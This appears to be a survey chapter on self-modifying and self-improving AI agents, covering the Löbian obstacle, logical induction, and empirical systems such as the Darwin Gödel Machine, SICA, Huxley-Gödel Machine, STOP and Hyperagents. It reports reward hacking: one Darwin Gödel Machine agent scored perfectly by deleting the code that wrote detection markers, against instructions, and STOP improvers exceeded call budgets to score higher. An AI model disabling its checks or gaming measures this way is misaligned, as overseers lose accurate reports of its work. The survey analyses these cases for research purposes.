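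Workshop participants then looked for tests that these designs fail, such as the notebook problem. An agent that is out of memory records a theorem in a notebook after proving it. A week later it reads the entry and concludes that it once proved the theorem. For the usual Löbian reasons, it cannot conclude that the theorem is true, and may have to prove it again. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "T proves φ" as if it were φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem in a sense, but not the original obstacle.

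The summary also describes an "AI suicide problem". Many agents with a strict safety requirement would destroy themselves rather than keep running, because they cannot prove that they will be safe later. The waterfall agents avoid this by creating slightly different successors, but that means rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code. Parametric polymorphism also avoids the problem, though Yudkowsky objected that it does so only because the passage of time turns the agent into a slightly different one.

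In the imitation problem, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself choose action *a* in the same situation. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save a lot of computation by copying the choice. None of the designs allows this. One commenter thought they were right not to, because if a reliable predictor told such an agent that it was about to take action *a*, the agent would conclude that *a* must be safe and take it, whatever *a* was. Demski changed the problem so that the copy must have made its decision on its own, or at the end of a chain of copies that starts with one that did. As with the button, some agent must have reached the decision without relying on another's.

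### Trust as a matter of probability

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove, so an agent that reasons with probabilities may be able to avoid it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

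One consequence is a form of self-trust, for which *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a precise theorem. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability on day *n* and let *m* be a later day. For large *n*, the theorem amounts to

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is at least p) is approximately p or more

Conditional on later assigning φ a probability of at least 90%, the program assigns φ a probability of about 90% or more now. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference. This does not force the program to accept φ now. If it assigns a 30% chance to its later probability reaching 90%, self-trust requires it to give φ a probability of only about 27%. The corresponding rule in logic, □φ → φ, would have committed it to φ itself.

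The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about any one day or any particular change. *Logical Induction* proves that one can ruin all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. A system that made an irreversible change on that day would therefore be unprotected. The theorem also covers only a program's trust in its own later beliefs, whereas a self-modifying system needs to evaluate a different program and what that program will do.

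Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination either. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a probabilistic system to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it has almost the same problem with the button. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. They also allow a chain of agents in which nobody presses the button.

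*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) moves from beliefs to decisions. By its definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the opportunity and a specified set of possible modifications. The paper sketches proofs that certain agents using *updateless decision theory* trust themselves in this sense. Under this theory, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

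If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, a short proof shows that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the environment rewards only what the agent does, not how it comes to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because one calculation decides everything in advance and no version of the agent has to rely on another.

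An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to choose red the other time, red is the better choice now, and it can get stuck with $5. It would then have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. The agent in their main theorem knows that its later version will follow the same decision rule, but not which action the rule will select. Forcing the later version to take a particular action is never worth more than letting it choose, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

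The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A self-modification can alter the agent's response to only one observation and cannot cause further self-modifications, which excludes the chains of changes that matter most for meta-learning. The agent must also value its best later action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They suspect that the limit on modifications can be relaxed considerably, but not removed entirely for an agent that has to learn. Such an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time, so it cannot learn how good permanent changes are.

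Logical induction might eventually replace the assumption about later actions with something more realistic, but it does not yet fit this decision theory, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Even a complete theorem would show only that the agent has no reason to change, much like Everitt and colleagues' result for optimal planners.

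### Whether practical systems need this

Engineers routinely replace programs with better ones without proving that the new ones are trustworthy, and the self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 also rely on tests rather than proofs. Software tools prove useful facts about real programs every day, although theorems show that no tool can do so for all programs. These facts suggest, but do not prove, that the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for agents that nobody will build. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked reviewers of MIRI's work whether the obstacle was real and important. One was sceptical but said that people could reasonably disagree, and suspected that those who saw nothing to debate had not thought hard about the case for taking the obstacle seriously.

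Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system will probably use it when it needs very high confidence in some property of its successor. The need for such confidence grows with the number of changes, since a one-in-a-million risk of disaster per change becomes a 63% risk over a million independent changes. They also expect similar problems in systems that do not use proofs. A few idealized systems show that using probabilities does not remove the problems, but they provide little evidence about agents built on language models. In an online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one defender of the work admitted that its usefulness for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain", and valued it mainly for stating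 a difficulty precisely enough to work on.

The procrastination paradox applies to more systems than the Löbian obstacle, which arises only when a system requires a proof before accepting a change. The paradox can arise whenever a system values a change for what its successors are expected to achieve. A gate that uses only measured scores avoids the paradox because it ignores expected gains, but for the same reason it rejects enabling changes. If the gate also uses a forecast of later gains, which may come from a language model, something has to ensure that those gains eventually arrive.

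Interest in proofs has also revived. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth reconsidering programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, people can establish properties of the whole system even as its code changes. A language model could write the proofs without having to be trusted, because a separate program would check them. As long as that checker stays fixed, the Löbian obstacle need not arise, because the people who installed the checker vouch for it from outside the system. The obstacle returns if the system has to approve a new checker as powerful as the old one.

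## Choosing agents by the success of their descendants

The self-improving coding agents of 2025 and 2026 test each change and keep old versions of themselves, so a system can make several different changes to the same agent and compare the results. The success-story algorithm could not do this because it had only a single life.

In this approach, a change is "sound" if it leads to a better agent at the end of the search. The evidence for this is a record of test results. To choose which agent to modify next, some systems use each agent's own score, while others use the results of its whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

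### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
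3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, the best children attempt a further 140.

The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if the child scores worse than its parent. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

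1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely modified. An agent that solves half its tasks but has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050, close to the 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20%. Each child lowers its parent's weight, however well the child performs.

The main run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks that people had checked were solvable. After 80 iterations, the best score on 200 of these tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, up from 14.2% for the original agent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick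 the best one.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping weaker agents as stepping stones. It shows that a lower-scoring agent can have an excellent descendant, but not that the changes that lowered the two scores enabled the later gains, because a different change to the same parents might have done just as well.

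The agents cannot change the rules for picking parents and filling the archive, and *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the step for writing the instructions for each change is also fixed.

### Taking parts of the system away

Zhang and colleagues tested their design with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
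| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modify the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: always modify the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it discards the better agent after a bad change and has to build on the damaged one. The greedy version can always return to the best agent it has found, so comparing against it is a better test of whether a system should also modify agents that score less well. In that comparison, also modifying weaker agents added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

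Some of this advantage may come from spending more. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the one without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the greedy version's scores vary as little, chance is unlikely to explain its score of 30.0%. There is no such estimate of variation for SWE-bench, and the simulation by He leaves open the possibility that much of the rise there came from selecting lucky changes.

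The winning agents' scores are also somewhat too high, because choosing the highest score tends to favor agents that were lucky on the tests. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, solved 14.0% and 14.2%, respectively.

The greedy version imitates SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, developed at about the same time. SICA also keeps an archive, but it always gives the next change to the agent with the highest utility so far:

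U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time are measured per problem and count only up to these limits. An agent that runs out of time gets half the utility. In a run of 15 iterations that cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

The score rose unevenly. It was 44% at iteration 12, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. SICA has the best agent so far make the next change, so the bad version at iteration 13 delayed progress by only one iteration.

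Under this formula, an agent that instantly gave up on every problem at no cost would have a utility of 0.5, the same as an agent that solved every problem but took the full 300 seconds and $10 each time. Robeyns and colleagues do not report an agent that exploited this, but a greedy search has no way to correct for a wrong measure of success.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that exploited its measure of success. The language model behind the agents sometimes generated false reports of running a tool, with made-up output. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that avoided this fault. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could get up to 2 points per task, one for avoiding such imitations and another for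 using real tools throughout.

Over 150 iterations, one lineage of agents genuinely got better at detecting invented tool calls and removing them from the text, reaching a score of 1.67. Another agent got the full 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to alter them. The check then had no markers to find, even if the model went on inventing tool calls.

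The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating, which they call objective hacking, was more common when the code was visible. They discovered this case by reading the agent's changes. The selection rule could not have detected it, since it ranked this agent as the best in the archive.

Judging agents by their descendants would not have solved the problem either. The cheating agent's children would inherit the disabled check, so its whole clade would score highly. Descendants' results can correct a score that reflects luck or measures only short-term performance, but they can't correct a faulty test, because the same error affects every generation's score.

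### Metaproductivity

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They define an agent's *metaproductivity* as how good the agents eventually descended from it through self-modification will be. A high-scoring agent may have worse descendants than a mediocre one, which they call the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. Their system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades in 1957.

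They define two versions. Let 𝒯 be the present tree of agents and π the search rule, which decides what to modify, what to test and which agent to return at the end. Suppose the search modifies agent *a* next and then follows π until its budget runs out, leaving a final tree 𝒯_B. Then

global metaproductivity: GMP_π(𝒯, a) = E[U(the agent that π would select from all of 𝒯_B)]

clade metaproductivity: CMP_π(𝒯, a) = E[U(the agent that π would select from *a*'s clade in 𝒯_B)]

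U is the share of tasks that an agent solves on average. If the search selects by true utility, CMP is the expected maximum of U over the clade. GMP has the same form as Q, the value of a change, except that the state is a whole tree instead of one system.

GMP measures what the whole search will achieve, which is the true objective, while CMP measures only the part that comes from agent *a*'s own line. Suppose the tree contains an agent that solves 60% of tasks, and no descendant of *a* will ever exceed 50%. The CMP of *a* is then at most 50%, but its GMP is at least 60%, because the search can always return the better agent.

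Both quantities depend on π, so the same agent can have different metaproductivity under different searches. In the earlier example, the enabling change B lowers the score to 39 but makes each later change worth 8 points. Suppose two changes remain and the tree also holds an agent with 48 points. If the search modifies B's agent once, reaching 47, and then moves to the highest-scoring agent, B's clade stays at 47. If the search makes both changes within the clade, it reaches 55.

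### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. They give four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility matters, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
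- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

Their appendix adds that the budget is finite and known, and that the Gödel machine has a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function.

The Gödel machine in this setting always chooses between two agents, a parent and the parent's latest child, and then modifies the one it chose. When the budget runs out, it must return the last parent or the last child. Since it can never go back to an agent it rejected, every agent it can still reach belongs to the clade of the one it chooses. An agent's CMP is therefore exactly the value of choosing it, so the best decision is to pick the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if there is a tie.

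The proof is correct but simple, because the oracle already provides what the successors will achieve. The assumptions also remove two constraints on the original machine, its single life and the resources its proof search uses.

The theorem also does not establish how much a system loses if its CMP values are slightly wrong. An error of a few points could reverse a close choice, and that choice might determine all the later ones. The theorem's oracle gives values for a machine that only chooses between a parent and its child, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches a tree by a different rule and estimates CMP from limited tests. It may still work well, but the theorem does not extend the Gödel machine's guarantee to it.

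### Estimating the value of a clade

The estimate adds up all the tests that the members of a clade have taken:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in *a*'s clade / (passes + failures in *a*'s clade)

An agent with modest scores can get a high estimate if its descendants do well. As in the success-story algorithm, an early change gets credit for what came after it. The evidence is better here because an agent can have several children, and each is a separate trial of what its lineage can produce.

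The formula takes an average, while CMP is defined in terms of the best agent. Two clades of three agents each illustrate the difference.

| Clade | Passes / tests for each agent | Pooled rate | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with equal testing | 20/50, 30/50, 5/50 | 36.7% | 60% |
| Y, with equal testing | 22/50, 23/50, 24/50 | 46.0% | 48% |
| X, with more tests for the better child | 20/50, 36/60, 1/10 | 47.5% | 60% |

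The definition ranks X above Y because X's lineage includes the best agent. With equal testing, the estimate ranks Y higher because X's one bad child lowers the average. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, so X's good child gets more weight than its bad one. In this example, that is just enough to put X ahead. The estimate can still undervalue an agent whose changes are risky but occasionally excellent.

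At each step, the search can either *expand*, by having an agent produce a child, or *evaluate*, by running one agent on one task. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine always test a new child immediately, and may run dozens of tests on it even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates the two decisions. It expands when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where *N* is the number of tests so far, and evaluates otherwise. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. SICA runs every agent on the full set of tasks, so with 800 tests and a set of 60 tasks it could test only 13 agents.

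To choose an agent, the system uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws a plausible pass rate for each agent at random, from a distribution based on the results so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. If *s* is the number of passes and *f* the number of failures, the distribution is

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

The counts *s* and *f* cover the whole clade's results for expansion but only the agent's own for evaluation. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so a high draw sometimes gives it another chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the distributions and concentrates the search on the agents that appear best.

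At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest 1st percentile for its own pass rate, a value that its true rate very probably exceeds. This helps prevent the system from choosing a new agent that was lucky on a few tests. An agent that passed 5 out of 5 tests has a 1st percentile of about 46%, so it ranks below one that passed 50 out of 60.

A new agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and the estimate is its own benchmark score, the measure that Wang and colleagues criticize in other systems. Before its first test it has no score either, and the formula treats it as if its pass rate were centred on 50%. On Polyglot, where agents in these experiments solved between 20% and 31% of the tasks, an untested agent will usually look better than any tested clade. This encourages exploration, and the system tends to test such an agent soon, but it may produce a child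 before there is any evidence in its favour.

Even an agent's first results can mislead, because the system runs many tests in parallel and easy tasks usually finish first. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse, and that this effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests. But in a run with 800 tests and about 55 agents, the average agent gets fewer than 15 tests.

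### How well the estimate predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues checked their estimate on the finished trees. For each agent, they recorded the best score among its descendants, leaving out the agent itself. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the number each method uses to choose agents. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the agent's own score, while Wang and colleagues' method uses the pooled rate. They removed the agent and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled rate, because otherwise the estimate would have included some of the results it was meant to predict.

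| Correlation with the best descendant's score | SWE-bench (60 tasks), weighted | SWE-bench (60 tasks), unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted figures, predictions based on more tests count more. On both benchmarks, the pooled rate predicts the best descendant better than an agent's own score does. The own-score correlations are all positive, so a good score is still some sign of good descendants.

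The size of the advantage is less certain, because on SWE-bench it depends heavily on the weighting. Without weights, the pooled rate's lead over SICA's measure shrinks from 0.334 to 0.068. The largest weights go to agents with many tested descendants. An agent's clade contains the clades of all its descendants, so these agents' clades overlap and their data points are far from independent.

Each method's figure also comes from a different tree, the one that method grew. A fairer test would apply both measures to the same agents. SICA's tree on SWE-bench was especially small because SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests, or about six agents at 60 tests each.

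The two measures also become available at different times. An agent's own score is available soon after the system creates it, while the pooled rate in this analysis uses the descendants that existed at the end of the search. The pooled rate therefore shows that if some branches of a family did well, the best branch usually did well too. But the search has to choose agents much earlier, when most of those descendants do not yet exist.

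### Final scores, cost and transfer

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

| | Start | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| CPU-hours | | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours | | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine narrowly came first on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, 56.7% is 34 of 60 tasks and 53.3% is 32. The Polyglot figures match 18 and 16 tasks solved out of 59 by the two best methods. Two agents that each had an independent 55% chance of solving each of 60 tasks would differ by two or more tasks over three-quarters of the time. The statistical methods discussed later address how many tests a reliable comparison needs.

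The saving in computing time is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and almost 7 times fewer on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues attribute this to running expansions and evaluations in parallel without waiting for one another. A search that chose parents by their own scores could also do this. The main comparisons do not include such a search, so it is unclear how much the clade estimate contributes to the scores or the saving.

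A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 8,000 tests and GPT-5 mini. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. The winning agent outscored every human-designed agent on the benchmark's leaderboard that used the same model. The run shows that the whole method can improve an already decent agent. Neither of the other methods had a run of this size, so this one provides little evidence about whether choosing by clade is better than choosing by score.

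SWE-bench Verified has also turned out to be less reliable than assumed in these experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Memorized solutions alone cannot explain the rise to 61.4%, since the model was the same before and after. But a change that helped the model recall a known solution or satisfy a faulty test would have counted as an improvement.

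Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, of which 207 do not appear in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 34.8% of those 207 and the evolved agent solved 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. SWE-agent, the leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the evolved agent. With the stronger GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8%, one task more than the best entry on the leaderboard, though that entry used a different company's model. The results support the claim that the evolved agent matches good human designs and that its changes also help on tasks that were not used to select them.

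Models might have seen the older tasks, so Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on a small version of SWE-bench-Live, which has newer ones. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous best entry.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results varied more. When Zhang and colleagues switched their best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model. When they switched their best Polyglot agent to either of two other models, its changes improved its score by only 1.2 or 1.3 points.

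Reported scores are higher for later systems, but most of these use newer models. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists a system that writes new tools while it works and whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Such scores can't show which way of choosing parents is best, because the models differ too.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade-based choice of parent but gives the agent more evidence when it modifies itself. Earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt at one task. This system can also show the agent attempts at two different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the task it failed. If the agent fails two tasks for the same reason, comparing the attempts narrows down the possible causes. If another lineage solved the task, the difference between its attempt and the agent's may point to the fault.

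Liu and colleagues' search raised the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. They also report consistent gains over earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot, and support their design with a mathematical model and a simulation. The simulation gives changes based on comparisons a higher chance of fixing a fault, so it shows how this advantage would build up over many changes, but only the benchmarks can provide evidence that the advantage exists.

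## Testing whether a system gets better at improving itself

When a self-modifying agent's score rises from 20% to 50%, the agent has become better at its tasks but may not have become better at changing itself. He's simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that an editor that never improves can produce the same rise if a search tries enough of its edits and keeps those that happen to raise the score. A whole clade (an agent and its descendants) can do well for the same reason, so good descendants don't show that self-modification has improved.

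A change to the part of a system that makes changes is "sound" here if later changes produce larger gains than they would have without it. This is a version of higher long-run value, and testing for it requires a controlled comparison.

### What the comparison must hold fixed

Suppose an agent's improver, the part that writes the changes, raised the agent's score from 20 to 35 in 50 attempts, and a new improver then raised it from 35 to 45 in the next 50. These figures don't show which improver is better. The new one gained less, but it started from a better agent, which is usually harder to improve. It may also have had the advantage of a longer record of past failures.

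A fair comparison of two improvers gives both the same starting agent, tasks, language model, number of attempts and rule for choosing the best result. Each improver also has to stay unchanged during the test, because if it rewrites itself after ten of fifty attempts, the other forty test its successors.

The tasks should be new to both improvers. After a hundred iterations on paper review, an improver may have stored useful facts about that task, and it would do well there even if it had learned nothing about making changes in general. It also helps to have the new improver work on the old task-solving code and the old improver work on the new code. The system has become better at changing itself if the gains are larger with the new improver, but has only acquired a better starting point if they are larger with the new task-solving code.

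*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls it a *recursive gain* when a system contributes to a successor that needs less work to achieve a similar improvement, or that achieves a bigger one with the same resources and information. Its criterion for recursive self-improvement is that such gains continue along a series of systems. Comparing one old improver with one new one can therefore establish a single gain, but not that the gains continue.

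### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) describes an early test of this kind with language models. The improver *I* is a short program that takes a utility function *u*, a solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). The seed improver asks the model for several new versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest utility.

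An improver is itself a piece of code, so another improver can work on it. Its score, the *meta-utility*, is the average utility of the solutions it produces:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The tasks, initial solutions and model stay the same, so a higher meta-utility means the improver makes better changes to other programs.

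In the main task, each string of ten bits has a label that depends on whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then used one of the better improvers from after four rounds on five other tasks, without changing it further.

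| Task | Initial solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String Grid Distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improvement carried over to every task, though this result is for a single, selected improver. The model did not see the original task while rewriting the improver, so the new code is less likely to be a disguised solution to that task.

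The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 12% of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because many of Mixtral's changes were harmless, such as better documentation. GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at rewriting the improver, even though the seed improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65% against 61%). GPT-4's starting score was lower partly because it wrote more complex solutions that ran out of time.

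Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on other tasks need not be better at improving itself. One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how this can happen. It proposed improving programs by replacing strings in random lines, with a low probability per line. Short solutions often survived this undamaged, but the improver's longer code did not. Meta-utility measures only an improver's performance on the other tasks, and the main experiments lack a comparison in which the seed improver makes all the revisions. The experiments show that a language model can write a better improver, but not that the better improver was then better at writing the next one.

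They also found it hard to keep the budget fixed. When they did not strictly enforce the limits on calls to the model and the utility function, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. An apparent gain in skill can therefore come only from making more calls.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they got better at coding, but getting better at writing poetry gives an agent no such advantage. *Hyperagents*, a later project also led by Jenny Zhang, drops the assumption that skill at a task carries over to self-modification.

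A *hyperagent* is a single editable program with two parts. The *task agent* solves the tasks, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. At the start, the task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent is told only to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent can look at earlier agents, their results and the number of iterations left. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

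In one experiment, agents read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. They also wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its torso as high as possible, which requires jumping. The researchers ran each method five times for 100 iterations.

| Median test score (95% interval) | Paper review | Robot rewards |
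|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Initial meta agent makes all the changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

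The third row is the important one for self-improvement. It uses the same archive, tasks and models as the full system, but the first meta agent writes every change. Its much lower scores suggest that rewriting the meta agent helped.

The zeros exaggerate the difference in paper review. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, while random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from getting the format right. This is less of a problem in the robot task, where the gap between the full system and the frozen meta agent is smaller but in the same direction.

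Five runs is also a small sample, so a 95% bootstrap interval for the median extends from the worst run to the best. The researchers report that the full system beats the frozen version with p < 0.05 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so they presumably used a one-sided test or an approximation.

The full system's lead over the version that people had customized was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the full system raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0%), a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. An editable meta agent therefore gave no visible advantage in coding, where skill at the task and skill at self-modification already overlap. In the other domains, its benefit was automating work that people would otherwise have done by hand.

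### Moving the meta agent to a new domain

To test the meta agent's skill directly, the researchers moved it to a third domain, grading solutions to problems from mathematics olympiads. The grader must give each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is how often it agrees with human experts. They defined the measure

imp@k = test score of the best of *k* generated agents − test score of the starting agent

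where results on separate validation tasks determine which agent counts as the best. The same meta agent writes all *k* changes and cannot change itself, so the measure meets the requirement that the improver stay frozen. All the tests used k = 50.

The starting agents scored about 0.0. Fifty iterations with the initial meta agent gave an imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0–0.130). Agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine also scored 0.0 (0.0–0.010), so their earlier gains had not carried over. Hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards scored 0.630 (0.540–0.630).

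Each of these hyperagents included both a task agent and a meta agent, so the task agent might have been responsible for the result. To check, the researchers reran the test after removing either all the changes to the task agent or all the changes to the meta agent.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
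| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the swap test, and the gain clearly goes with the meta agent. The worst of the five runs with only a transferred meta agent scored 0.55, nearly as high as the best of the ten runs without one (0.56). This is the best evidence so far that a system built on a language model has become better at making changes, not only at its tasks.

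It is less clear what the meta agents had become better at. The initial grader, like the initial paper reviewer, scored zero because of its output format. In most runs, the initial meta agent did not solve this problem in 50 attempts, while the transferred ones always did. Even random guessing among the four grades would score about 0.25. The test shows that the transferred meta agents can get an agent working in an unfamiliar domain, but it gives less evidence about whether they are better at improving one that already works. Starting both kinds of meta agent from a competent grader would test that.

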